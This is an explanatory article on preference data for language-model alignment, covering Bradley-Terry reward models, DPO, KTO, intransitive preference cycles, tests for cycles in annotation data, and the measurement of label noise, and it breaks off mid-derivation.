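# Intransitive and Noisy Preference Data in Language Model Alignment, and the Case for Unpaired Feedback

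## How preference labels are used to train a language model

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. Most of it uses pairwise preferences, where an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A smaller family of methods uses unpaired feedback, where the annotator marks a single answer as desirable or undesirable. The best known of these is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced in 2024. Part of the argument for it is that paired data has several faults. How much those faults matter depends on how training uses each pair.

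### From pretraining to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Pretraining makes the model fluent and gives it most of its knowledge, but does not make it an assistant. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Manning, 2026) compares two models' responses to a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, online gambling rules and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama model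 further, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining but on far less text. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, used about 10,000 examples. After this step the model answers questions, but someone has to write every training answer, and the data contain no examples of what to avoid.

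Comparisons avoid both limits. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The losing answer in each pair is also an example of what not to produce. The classic way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators choose between them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a single score in line with those choices. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

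### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number in place of a next-token distribution. The annotators never supplied a number for any answer. They only chose, so developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

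$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If answers A and B have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, annotators should prefer A with probability e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.2) = 3.32 / 4.54, or about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. A reward model trained on pairs therefore has no zero point. Developers can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt without changing a single predicted preference, so they can learn from the data which answer is better, but not whether either is good.

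To train the reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the annotator's choice, −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the preferred answer and l the other. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The loss for a label that disagrees with the scores grows as the gap between them widens. At a gap of 4, the loss is 0.02 for a label that agrees with the scores and 4.02 for one that disagrees. A wrong label therefore has the most influence when the reward model was confident in the correct order.

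Giving each answer a single score also ranks the answers. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 2.2, 1.2 and 0.2 fit both rates and give A an 88% chance of beating C. Any scores that keep the first two preferences must also favour A over C, because r_A > r_B and r_B > r_C imply r_A > r_C. This holds for any model that gives each answer one number and predicts that the higher number wins more often, whether or not it uses the logistic curve.

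If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70 to 30, their preferences form a cycle, also known as an intransitive preference. The three score gaps around the loop must add up to zero, and by symmetry the best fit makes all three scores equal. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, so it fails to capture the 70% preference found in every comparison. More data of the same kind will not fix this.

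In *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies his book, Lambert traces the single score to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which lets one number represent a person's preferences only if they meet certain conditions, including transitivity. He argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, though in the book he describes the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation that often works well. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) also treat its use as common and successful. They note, however, that the model came from matching players in games, and that it was unclear why it should carry over to answers, since annotators compare only a sparse sample of them. These sources don't establish how many cycles real preference data contain.

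### The KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply push the language model towards whatever scores highest. That tends to go wrong. The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Rafailov and colleagues name a further danger, that the model collapses onto a single high-scoring answer and loses its variety. So RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

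$$\text{maximise} \quad \text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer the trained model writes, we divide the probability that model gives the answer by the probability the reference model gives it, then take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers. If the two models are identical, it is zero. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.37.

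β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. For a given set of scores, the model that best balances high scores against drift has an exact formula: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the earlier answers with scores 1.2 and 0.2 are the only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the best model produces the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes the model almost certain to give an answer that annotators only mildly prefer to the alternative.

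Language models have too many possible answers to apply the formula directly, so developers approximate the optimum with reinforcement learning, typically using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). This training is slow, mainly because the model must keep generating new answers, and it is often unstable.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The formula for the best model can be turned around. Instead of starting from scores and working out the model, one starts from the model and works out the scores that it must be optimal for:

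$$r(x,y) = \beta \, \big[\, \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π(y|x) the model's probability of writing that answer, and π_ref the reference model's. Z(x) is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible answer that nobody can compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to one prompt. In the subtraction Z(x) cancels. What is left is the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

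$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \, [\, s(y_w) - s(y_l) \,] \big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other answer. The implied reward of an answer, s(y), is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π_θ to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The loss subtracts s(y_l) from s(y_w), multiplies the difference by β, and applies σ to get a Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is high when this probability is low. Training averages the loss over the dataset. Lambert's *Lecture 6* implements this computation in four lines of code.

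At the start of training, the trained and reference models are the same, so both implied rewards are zero, σ gives a predicted preference of 50%, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. A predicted preference of 73% requires a scaled gap of 1. With β = 1, the gap in implied reward is then 1, so the odds of writing the preferred answer over the other have risen by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the gap must be 10, and the odds rise by a factor of roughly 22,000. As in RLHF, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model to fit the labels.

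Each pair's influence on the update also varies. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment, carries a weight near 1 for pairs that the implied rewards order contrary to the label and near 0 for pairs they order as labelled by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The weight is a drawback when the label is wrong, since a mislabelled pair can get the same high weight as a pair the model has not yet learned.

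Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, implied rewards of −2 and −5 give the same loss as +3 and 0. Lambert cites a training run of a small open model, Olmo 1B, in which the gap widened as it should, but the probability of the preferred answers could still drift down.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is much simpler than PPO but makes the same assumption about preferences. Each answer still has one implied reward, so DPO ranks answers transitively, as a reward model does. Z(x) cancels only when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO cannot use a single answer marked good or bad. KTO replaces the second answer with a baseline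 called the reference point.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

DPO appeared in May 2023 and caught on that autumn, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Through 2024, DPO and its many variants were the standard tool of open model builders. Preference training has since become a smaller part of a longer training process. Lambert's book places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematics problem, so annotators don't need to compare responses. According to Lambert, preference training mainly improves style and qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

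Published recipes support Lambert's account. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model of 2025, reversed the emphasis by using large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems early and adding reward models trained on general preferences only in the last stage, to refine the result. Several developers in 2026, including Xiaomi and NVIDIA, train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. Lambert stresses that recipes still differ widely between laboratories.

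Lambert says in his eighth lecture that almost everyone who does preference training still trains on pairs. He says developers seldom make extensive use of alternatives such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which they can train on with KTO.

### Paired and unpaired records

The two kinds of data look much alike on disk. Here is an invented paired record:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Other answer |
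|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, which became the seat of Parliament in 1927. | Canberra. |

And here are two unpaired records for the same prompt:

| Prompt | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, which became the seat of Parliament in 1927. | desirable |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | undesirable |

Developers can always make the second table from the first. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this by splitting n pairs into 2n single answers and counting every preferred answer as desirable and every other answer as undesirable. The paper calls this assumption naive. In the example, "Canberra." would be counted as undesirable, but it is correct, and an annotator who saw it alone might well have marked it desirable. A pair records which of two answers was preferred, but not how good either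 one is. Unpaired labels place each answer above or below some standard, so if both answers land above it, the order between them is lost. An unpaired dataset also needs only one answer per prompt, which is how a product with a thumbs-up button collects its data.

### Three complaints about paired data

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe pairwise preference data as relatively scarce and expensive to collect, and binary labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. They also argue that real feedback is noisy and intransitive. According to their analysis, DPO will do better on datasets with sufficiently little noise and intransitivity, and KTO will do better on datasets with enough of them.

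Their support for these claims is uneven. For cost, they cite an earlier survey of the problems with RLHF. For noise, they cite a 1999 consumer psychology paper on how stable people's preferences are, and they reason that public preference datasets contain labels from many people who probably disagree to some extent. That inference is plausible, but they don't count the bad labels in the datasets.

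Their use of "intransitivity" needs more care. Their theorem on the subject concerns two answers to one prompt, with a majority of labels favouring one and a minority favouring the other. Those labels contradict each other, but they cannot form a cycle, which takes at least three answers. The difference matters in practice because the Bradley-Terry model can represent contradictory labels. It fits a 70 to 30 split between two answers with a score gap of 0.85, but no set of scores can reproduce a cycle with that split on each of its three pairs.

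## Testing a preference dataset for cycles

Contradictory labels are about the same pair, while each label in a cycle is about a different pair, so a dataset can have either fault without the other. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of each. One imaginary judge shuffles the candidates at random in each run and reports every comparison by that order. Each run is free of cycles, but two runs contradict each other on about half the pairs. Another judge reports the same cycle in every run, so its labels never contradict each other.

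Real judges can differ in the same way. Pokharel and colleagues asked three small open models to rank people waiting for housing or emergency care, using four sets of cases. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four sets. Qwen produced the most cycles on three of them, but its rankings were the most stable on all four when the researchers repeated the exercise.

A published rate of "non-transitivity" may come mostly from ties rather than cycles. Suppose an annotator can't separate A from B or B from C, but prefers A to C. Strictly speaking, this breaks transitivity, and several papers count it. But it isn't a cycle, and a reward model can easily fit it by giving the three answers scores a small distance apart.

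### Where cycles come from

Suppose an annotator prefers the friendlier of two answers unless it has at least two more factual errors than the other. Answer A is warm and has two errors, B is polite and has one, and C is curt and has none. The annotator prefers A to B and B to C, because the friendlier answer has only one extra error in each pair, but prefers C to A, because A has two more errors than C. The annotator has applied the rule correctly each time and would give the same labels tomorrow.

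The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for this pattern in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky printed the prize on a card but showed the chance only as the shaded part of a circle, where a difference of 1 in 24 is hard to see. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing the first with the last. After a trial session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, he picked eight who had shown signs of this behaviour and had each of them choose between every pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the majority choices formed the predicted kind of cycle.

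Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a cycle in a person's majority choices doesn't show that the person ever held cyclic preferences. The person may hold different rankings on different trials, and the majorities over 20 trials can then cycle even though every ranking is transitive. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". So if varying transitive rankings produced the choices, the percentages of choices that agree with each statement can't add up to more than 200%, apart from sampling error. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that the data from many of them were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

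The same limit applies to a group of annotators. If each pair in a three-way cycle has a 70 to 30 majority, the majorities add up to 210%, so at least some of the annotators must have cyclic preferences themselves.

Weaker cycles need nothing of the kind. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
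| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three annotators, 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each annotator's preferences are transitive, but the majority vote is a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox. The three two-thirds majorities add up to 200%, the maximum possible when every annotator's preferences are transitive.

The same paradox can arise when attributes take the place of voters. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on training LLM judges, points out that this can happen to a judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of three dimensions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports an experiment comparing pairs of language models, in which each metric, such as accuracy, running time or output length, counted as one vote. Cycles were widespread, but the criterion was loose, since one cycle from any combination of three metrics was enough to mark a whole subject as cyclic.

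Finally, an annotator may make a mistake. Someone who ranks the answers A, B, C but clicks the wrong button when comparing A with C creates a cycle in the data that doesn't reflect their preferences.

### How many cycles errors produce by themselves

One misplaced error is enough to make a cycle, so a noisy dataset will contain some even if every annotator has transitive preferences. The question for a developer is how many to expect. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each of the three labels is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The three labels can come out in eight ways, and two of them are cyclic:

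- A beats B, B beats C, C beats A. Only the label on A and C is wrong, which has probability ε(1−ε)².
- B beats A, C beats B, A beats C. The label on A and C is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability ε²(1−ε).

Adding the two gives

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon] = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

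In a dataset with no cyclic preferences, 18.75% of triples would look cyclic if the error rate were 25%. If the annotators choose at random, the figure is 25%, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cyclic.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard, which is rarely true. People and LLM judges make more errors on answers of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had judges compare school texts in both presentation orders. On one of its two collections, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times for 66% of the pairs that human raters placed closest together, and for 96% of those furthest apart. In a triple, the most likely way for error to make a cycle is one wrong label on A and C, but A and C are further apart than either neighbouring pair, so their label is the least likely to be wrong.

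The table shows how large the effect is. The middle column uses ε(1−ε). The last column assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the three scores are equally spaced. For example, if annotators get neighbouring pairs wrong 25% of the time, neighbouring scores are 1.1 apart, A and C are 2.2 apart, and annotators get A versus C wrong only 10% of the time.

| Error rate on neighbouring pairs | Cyclic triples, same error rate on every pair | Cyclic triples, Bradley-Terry errors |
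|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 18.75% | 11.25% |
| 40% | 24% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |

A developer who compares a dataset's cycle rate only with ε(1−ε) could therefore miss real cycles, because that baseline is too high. The two columns differ most at low error rates and agree only when the answers are indistinguishable.

Pokharel and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. Under Bradley-Terry errors with equally spaced scores, the share of cyclic triples should fall towards zero as the number of items grows, because most triples then contain items that are far apart. In their data the share stayed roughly constant. But they drew their smaller sets at random from the full set, and a randomly drawn triple has the same chance of being cyclic regardless of the set's size, so the share would have stayed constant under almost any pattern of errors.

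Error rates also vary from prompt to prompt. If annotators never err on half the triples and choose at random on the other half, their average error rate is 25%, but only 12.5% of the triples will be cyclic, compared with 18.75% if the error rate were 25% on every triple.

Errors are also not always independent, so a low count of cycles doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. An LLM judge that always prefers the longer answer makes many mistakes but produces no cycles, because ranking answers by length is transitive. A judge that always picks the first answer it sees will produce cycles in 25% of triples if the developer shuffles the presentation order, and none if the developer always shows A before B and C, and B before C.

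If errors are independent, and annotators get A against C right at least as often as they get either neighbouring pair right, the expected share of cyclic triples can't exceed 25%. The chance of a cycle falls as A against C gets easier, so it is highest when that pair is as hard as the easier of the two neighbouring pairs. The chance is then ε(1−ε), where ε is the error rate on A against C, and this is never more than 25%. If the share in a large dataset is well above 25%, something other than independent error is producing the cycles.

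### Running the test

A developer first groups the answers by prompt. A dataset with one pair per prompt cannot show a cycle, no matter how inconsistent its annotators are, because a cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt. To test such a dataset, the developer would have to add a third answer to a sample of the prompts and collect the two missing comparisons for each.

A test can reveal cycles only if each pair was judged separately. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, note that a ranking of k answers can be split into k(k−1)/2 pairs. These pairs can't contain a cycle because they all follow one ranking, and neither can pairs made by scoring each answer once and comparing the scores. Haldar and colleagues' own training data would pass any test for cycles, since they scored five answers per prompt with a reward model and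 sorted them.

The next step is to draw a comparison graph for each prompt, with a point for every answer and an arrow from the preferred answer to the other in each compared pair. When a pair has several labels, the majority sets the direction of the arrow, and any disagreement among the labels is added to a separate count of contradictions. Tied pairs get no arrow.

The developer then counts the cyclic triples among the complete ones, meaning those with an arrow on all three pairs. If a random 40% of the possible pairs were labelled, about 6.4% of triples will be complete (0.4 cubed). Pokharel and colleagues show that the cyclic share among complete triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples, provided that the choice of pairs to label didn't depend on the outcomes. A developer who chooses to label the closest pairs breaks that condition and will find a larger cyclic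 share than in the full data.

When every pair under a prompt has an arrow, there is a shortcut. Let n be the number of answers and s_i the number of others that answer i beats. The number of cyclic triples is then

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all the triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and the sum counts those triples by their winner. The difference is the number of cyclic triples. Suppose five answers have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. There are 10 triples and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9, so there is one cycle, among the three answers with 2 wins each.

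If every pair of answers is labelled, checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves this for cycles of any length. In a sparsely labelled dataset, a four-answer cycle can exist without any complete triple, so it is worth also running an ordinary cycle-finding algorithm on the preference graph.

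Some authors report a coefficient of consistency, ζ, instead of the raw share of cyclic triples. It equals one minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible for that many answers. Pokharel and colleagues recommend it for ranking large groups. It's a poor choice for preference data because its average value for random preferences depends on the number of answers. With coin-flip preferences, ζ averages 0.5 for four answers and about 0.09 for thirty, while the raw share averages 25% in both cases.

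The next step is to compare the count of cyclic triples with the number expected from annotator error alone. Suppose 1,000 prompts have four answers each and a label on all six pairs, which makes 4,000 triples. If repeated labels suggest that annotators err on about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs, error alone would produce between about 320 and 750 cyclic triples. The higher figure assumes the same error rate on every pair, and the lower one assumes Bradley-Terry errors and four equally spaced scores. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the 11.25% in the earlier table applies only to the two triples made of adjacent answers. The other two triples span a wider gap and are cyclic about 4.8% of the time. Error alone could explain a count of 600, but a count of 1,400, or 35%, is above the range and needs another explanation. Triples under the same prompt share labels, so the margin of error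 has to come from resampling whole prompts, not single triples.

The last step is to relabel the suspects. For each cyclic triple, collect several fresh labels on all three pairs, with the answers in random order, and do the same for a random sample of triples that weren't cyclic. The comparison group is necessary because any set of triples chosen for looking odd will look less odd the second time. Extra labels affect the different kinds of cycle in different ways, as a calculation of the expected shares shows:

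| What lies behind the labels | Cyclic triples, one label per pair | Cyclic triples, majority of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| A true order, with 25% error on every pair | 18.75% | 9.3% |
| Three answers that annotators can't tell apart | 25% | 25% |
| A real cycle, 70 to 30 on each pair | 37% | 59% |

As labels accumulate, cycles caused by error become rarer and real ones become more common. If a cycle persists, having each annotator label all three pairs more than once helps identify the cause. If every annotator is consistent and only the majority preference forms a cycle, the annotators want different things. If the same person keeps producing the same cycle, they are probably weighing different attributes in different comparisons.

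### Cycles in the labels of LLM judges

Almost all published counts of cycles come from LLM judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare language models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a common benchmark. They treated each judge's preference as a probability and averaged it over both presentation orders, with two calls per order.

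The first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models break transitivity. Any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, so three comparisons can come out in 27 ways. Of these, 14 break transitivity, and 12 of those 14 involve a tie. The second measure has no cut-off. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the judge's probability for each pair and the probability the Bradley-Terry model would predict from the other two pairs, and it is zero when they match. It detects departures from the model even when the preferences don't form a cycle. For example, GPT-4-Turbo as judge rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's and gave GPT-4o a 68% win rate over Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model would then predict a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo over Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%.

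Xu and colleagues also repeated the first measure without the tie band, which leaves almost only real cycles. They did this for four groups of three models, chosen by how far apart the models were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
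| One ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

When ties are counted, GPT-3.5-Turbo looks several times worse than GPT-4-Turbo. It also looks worse on the distance measure, at about 0.26 in every group against 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. Without the tie band, both judges stay below 3%, and neither is clearly better. GPT-3.5-Turbo is still not a good judge, because swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging over the two orders left most of its preferences near 50%, which produced the many ties. Xu and colleagues suspect that what remained was a fixed bias, such as one toward longer answers, which would produce an orderly ranking and few cycles.

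They conclude that non-transitivity comes partly from position bias and partly from shifts in the judge's criteria. The evidence for the second cause is weak. In the group where all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 68 instructions, and on 67 of them its verdict on at least one pair depended on the order of the answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding made its verdicts less sensitive to order but roughly doubled the number of instructions with cycles, from 23 to 47.

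Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted only strict cycles. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three queries per pair. For coherence, the share of cyclic triples ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.1% for Mistral Small. Gupta and Kumar stress that these averages obscure how many documents contain cycles, since between 33% and 67% had at least one, depending on the judge and the criterion. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a 0.8% rate gives an average of about 0.45 cycles per document, and it is unsurprising that a third of documents have at least one.

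In their worst case, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples for one document were cyclic (30.4%). Coin flips would give 14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the judge ordered these summaries no more consistently than chance. Per-document counts help find cases like this one.

The error rate inferred from the same study depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If every verdict had the same chance of error, a cyclic share of 4.1% would imply an error rate of about 4%. Under Bradley-Terry errors with eight equally spaced summaries, it would imply about 29% on neighbouring pairs, because most triples then contain summaries that are far apart and easy to order.

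In the most recent measurements, Brocai and Becker tested six judges on school reading passages and student essays, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with presentation order. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both collections. Nearly all the violations were triples in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. These made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, with the highest rate from Gemma 3 4B, the judge whose verdicts changed most often with the order. Counting changed verdicts as ties removes the weakest labels before the test, so a dataset with one label per pair would probably show more cycles. The texts were also not answers from language models.

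*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures closest to alignment data. Llama 3 models judged answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with ratings from a language model. Preferences were intransitive in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The paper counts every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C. In its main experiments the judge could declare a tie, and if that was also true here, some of these cases are ties between A and C rather than cycles.

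### Cycles in human-labelled data

Researchers do not appear to have published a count of cycles in any human-labelled alignment dataset. Papers that propose ways of handling cycles tend to cite other work as evidence that cycles exist. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which covers the curation of a very large preference dataset, cites a 2024 paper for the claim that human preferences are often intransitive. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) cites Tversky for the cyclic patterns in human feedback. Tversky's study is weak support for that, because he selected participants who showed signs of intransitivity and gave them gambles designed to bring it out.

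Other evidence is indirect. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports better results after removing cycles, and infers from this that most of the cycles were noise. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs cycles from UltraFeedback ratings by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. This shows that conflicting criteria can generate cycles among realistic answers, but not how often annotators switch criteria in this way. For now, a developer who wants to know whether cycles are a problem in human labels will have to test their own data.

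### Majority cycles as the number of answers grows

Without counts, the strongest argument that human preferences contain cycles is mathematical. No reward model can reproduce a cycle, but Liu and colleagues prove that if the majority's preferences among a set of answers contain no cycles, the answers can be scored so that the majority's choice scores higher in every pair. They then ask how likely a cycle is when m annotators each rank n answers.

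Their first theorem assumes that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers, that annotators form their rankings independently, and that every possible ranking is equally likely. With three or more annotators, the chance of at least one majority cycle is then at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

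The case of three annotators shows why. Each annotator can rank three answers in six ways, which gives 216 combinations across the three annotators. A cycle appears only if the annotators hold the three rankings in the table above, or the three reverse ones, in any order. That is 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%. Thirty answers can be divided into ten separate groups of three. When all rankings are equally likely, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 44%, since triples that cut across groups can also form cycles. With 99 answers it is at least 85%.

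If all rankings were equally likely, annotators would have no shared sense of quality. Liu and colleagues' second theorem relaxes the assumption of equal likelihood. Each answer gets a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by drawing the top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then repeating the draw among the remaining answers. The same exponential bound holds if all the weights stay between two fixed limits as the number of answers grows, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

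The rate of majority cycles can depend heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. If three answers have weights of 9, 3 and 1, annotators prefer the first to the second, and the second to the third, by 75 to 25. The chance that three annotators produce a majority cycle is then 0.8%, compared with 5.6% when the answers are equally good. Majority cycles would therefore be rare in reward model training data that has a few answers per prompt, some plainly better than others.

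The theorem also concerns whether any cycle exists among the answers, not how common cycles are. With three annotators and equally likely rankings, the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 5.6% however many answers there are. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences. This follows if representing preferences means reproducing every majority preference, but a reward model that orders all but a few near-ties correctly may still be good enough to train on. There is more reason to worry when a prompt asks for an opinion or a matter of taste, because annotators can firmly hold opposite rankings of equally good answers.

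A cycle can exist without leaving the best answer in doubt. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A model that learned to give this fourth answer, called a Condorcet winner, would satisfy a majority against any alternative. Under the same assumptions, though, such winners become rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, the chance that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

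## Measuring label noise and its effect on training

A dataset can have many wrong labels and no cycles. To estimate how many labels are wrong, a developer has to check them against a reference, and the estimate depends on which reference they use.

### What a label can be wrong relative to

One way to measure label noise is for researchers, acting as experts, to relabel a sample of pairs and count how often their labels match the annotators'. This works well when the expert can verify the answers, as with code, and less well when two answers are similar in quality. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training on human choices, notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth and that even people who understood the task the same way disagreed. When the researchers and their hired annotators each picked the best of four texts, they made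 the same choice 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% of the time for summaries, compared with 25% by chance.

Another standard is the majority vote of several annotators. It is easy to apply, but it makes minority labels wrong by definition. If five people split three to two over which of two poems is better, this standard counts 40% of the labels as noise.

Experiments often use a gold reward model, whose scores are treated as the truth. This lets researchers corrupt a known share of the labels and measure how much the errors harm training, though nobody has such a model for real preferences.

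### From agreement to error

Reports on human-labelled datasets usually give an agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. To convert it to an error rate, suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each annotator independently misses it with probability ε. The two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

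$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

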